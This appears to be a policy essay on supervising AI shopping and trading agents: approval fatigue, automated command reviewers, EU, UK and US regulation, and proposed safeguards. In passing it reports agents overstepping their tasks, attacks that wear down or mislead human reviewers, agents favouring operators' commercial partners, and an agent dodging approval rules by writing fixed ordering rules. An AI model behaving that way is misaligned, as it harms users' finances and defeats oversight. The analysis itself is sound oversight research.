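Writing rules in advance doesn't help much if the rules only postpone the decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote 140 rules for an agent, but only 26 settled a decision in advance. The rest required the agent to ask. Under these rules, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, 133 of them with users' approval. A flat ban on sharing private data would have blocked every unwanted disclosure in the study without stopping any necessary action. For shopping, a rule like "never give a shop my date of birth" may protect someone better than "ask me about personal details".

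Attackers can also exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. A summary from the shop's or broker's computer would be harder to fake than one the agent writes.

If people get tired, asking less often can prevent more losses. Suppose an agent places 100 orders a month and 1% are wrong. Ninety could each lose $20, and ten could each lose $300. A customer who reviews all 100 and catches 10% of errors prevents an expected loss of:

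1% × 10% × (90 × $20 + 10 × $300) = $4.80

The reviews cost $25. A customer who reviews only the ten large orders and catches half the errors prevents an expected loss of $15 at a cost of $2.50.

### Software that checks the agent

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and the one Anthropic tested did equally well in long sessions, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands overall. It blocked 800 commands that human testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it had let through. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A broker could similarly pause an agent after three blocked orders.

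The 89% may not carry over to shopping or trading. A command that deletes a company's data is dangerous for almost anyone, but self-raising flour is the wrong purchase only for some recipes. To judge an order, an automated reviewer would need the customer's original instruction, which the shop or broker often doesn't have. If the reviewer ran on the same model as the agent, it might misread the instruction in the same way.

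Companies can combine automated checks with different levels of human supervision. According to the Singapore Consensus, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Such close supervision suits large payments, such as a mortgage payment, better than small routine purchases, such as dishwasher tablets.

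### Does the EU AI Act require human oversight of these agents?

The human oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't normally apply to shopping or trading agents, because it covers only high-risk systems. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) explains that the Act identifies these systems by their intended use in specific contexts. The financial uses it lists as high-risk are assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. Ordinary shopping and personal investing aren't listed. But a company that used an agent to decide which customers deserved a loan would have to meet the duty for that work.

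Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The developer must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The European Commission can add uses to the list of high-risk systems, but only within the eight areas the list already covers, such as employment and essential services.

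Other parts of the Act still apply, including its ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. But Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that a list of risky uses suits agents poorly, because an agent can harm its user in ways the list doesn't cover. For example, it might favour a product that pays the agent's operator a commission and costs the user more in fees.

### What British and European bodies have proposed

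Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, favours requiring confirmation only for risky actions. Its *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) describes an imaginary agent that cancels unused subscriptions, switches energy suppliers and shops within limits the user sets. The agent alerts the user before making irreversible decisions. The suggested safeguards include compulsory confirmation of high-risk actions, audit logs, and clear liability if the agent acts outside the user's instructions.

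The CMA doesn't define "high-risk", and a monthly price can make a purchase look smaller than it is. If an agent picks an 18-month broadband contract that costs £10 a month too much, the customer loses £180. A threshold based on the first payment would miss this.

The CMA opposes "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" and relies on existing law. Ashurst's *Free agent?* notes that the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for breaking consumer law, whether through people or AI agents. Those fines are for unlawful treatment of consumers, which doesn't include every bad purchase.

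The FCA expects financial firms to prepare more. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what its user has allowed it to do, and how that user can get help. They should also consider whether to accept payments an agent orders at all. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Mills Review, which the FCA published in July, calls for agents' authority to be limited, verifiable and revocable.

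Banks' identity checks may need to change too. British payment rules often require customers to prove their identity, for example with a code sent to their phone. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that these rules are designed for a person starting each payment and don't suit an agent that makes many. If the agent could read the codes, the checks would no longer prove that the customer was present.

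British regulators still depend partly on companies' cooperation. In a November letter to ministers, the CMA, the FCA and two other regulators complained that companies launching personal agents had not been "consistently early or open" in talking to them, according to Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026). The banks' trade body, UK Finance (2025), had argued against new rules too early. That is reasonable while the technology is changing quickly, but regulators can't easily judge when new rules are needed if companies don't tell them what they are about to launch.

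The European Law Institute, a non-profit organisation that drafts model laws, has written the most detailed proposal for consumer agents. Its members adopted 25 model articles in April 2025, according to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The articles have no legal force unless a legislature enacts them.

The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) explains the main articles. Article 6 requires suppliers to have consumers confirm purchases, give them a chance to object, or let them opt out entirely. The chance to object works much like a delay, since the order presumably goes ahead if the consumer does nothing. Article 22 limits when a consumer is bound by an agent that departs from reasonable expectations. That would help the customer whose agent paid $480 for sneakers despite a $300 limit, but the shop might have to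 bear a loss it couldn't have prevented.

At the webinar, law professor Sophia Tang raised concerns about fairness to shops and the burden on suppliers. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some provisions might go too far and discourage innovation. The institute is now working with UNCITRAL on standard contract terms, which companies could adopt without waiting for a new law.

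### Testing, registers, incident reports, loyalty and insurance

Individual customers can't test a model thoroughly or compare their losses with thousands of other people's. Governments have several ways to do both for them.

| Public arrangement | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Common faults, such as choosing whatever is at the top of the page | Faults that appear after an update |
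| Registration | Agents whose makers hide or have lost approval | Poor choices by a registered agent |
| Incident reporting | Small losses that many customers share | Losses that nobody notices |
| Duty of loyalty | Agents that favour their makers' partners | Honest mistakes |
| Compulsory insurance | Nothing in advance, but it pays for losses | Losses that the policy excludes |

The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a draft bill released on 29 June, combines a duty of loyalty with a register of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. According to Goodman, online platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to give registered agents access on fair terms. If Congress passed the bill, Amazon could no longer turn away every outside shopping agent.

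Registered agents would have to give users real-time records of their actions. Independent bodies could certify that an agent met its duties, and courts would presume that it had unless someone proved otherwise. In the mock-shop experiment, one update to Gemini changed which products it chose, so a certificate could quickly become outdated. Certifiers would have to repeat their tests after each major update, which could be expensive for small developers.

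The duty of loyalty addresses conflicts of interest, which approval handles badly. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosing a conflict isn't enough, because the customer may never see the options the agent rejected. They would place the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. But Goodman notes that an agent's genuine mistake about what a user wants can be hard to distinguish from favouritism. If an agent buys $18 dishwasher tablets from a shop that pays it commission, when another brand costs $15, the developer can say that the customer seemed to prefer the more expensive one. A court might need records of thousands of purchases to show a pattern of favouritism.

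Incident reporting would help most with losses too small for anyone to pursue. If an update makes an agent confuse the price per kilo with the price per bag, 100,000 customers might lose $3 each, or $300,000 in total, and few would complain. It is hard to decide who should report such errors, because the developer may have the instruction given to the agent while the shop has the record of returns.

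Compulsory insurance would ensure that someone could pay for an agent's mistakes, as it does for car accidents. Speakers at the European Law Institute's webinar discussed insurance, but neither the Institute's main articles nor Warner's draft appears to require it. If an agent places 200 orders a year, gets 1% wrong and loses an average of $20 on each mistake, insurance would cost at least $40 a year per customer. Insurers would also have to prepare for an update that causes every customer to claim on the same day. Trades would be harder to insure than purchases of goods, because a stock can fall even after a sensible purchase.

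### Should the law require approval of every order?

One argument for compulsory approval is that only the customer knows what they meant. A spending limit won't stop an agent from buying the wrong flour or a snowboard its owner already has. Approval also lets the customer stop an order before losing money, which matters most for trades that nobody can reverse. When many agents make the same error, approval slows the orders down, since a million customers won't all press "buy" in the same second. A law may be necessary because companies profit from extra orders and so have a reason to make approval easy to turn off. The poor results of approval in coding may not apply to a household that approves three purchases a week and understands all of them.

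The case against requiring approval for every order is that people would soon approve orders without reading them. The law would then offer customers little protection and could weaken their legal position, because someone who tapped "confirm" on a $480 order can hardly claim it was unauthorised. Compulsory approval would also remove much of the benefit of automated buying for people who are ill, busy or easily confused by shopping sites. Taken literally, it would ban stop orders and water pitchers that reorder their own filters, which few people want to ban. If the law exempted orders placed by fixed rules, an agent could avoid the approval requirement by writing a fixed rule to place its orders.

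The case for requiring approval is stronger for rare, expensive orders than for routine ones. A law could require approval when the possible loss is large and the customer can't undo it. It would cover the retiree's options trade and the 18-month broadband contract, but not a $6 water filter. Legislators would have to set the threshold by possible loss instead of price, and apply it to the total when an agent splits a purchase into several orders. Customers could still choose to approve every order.
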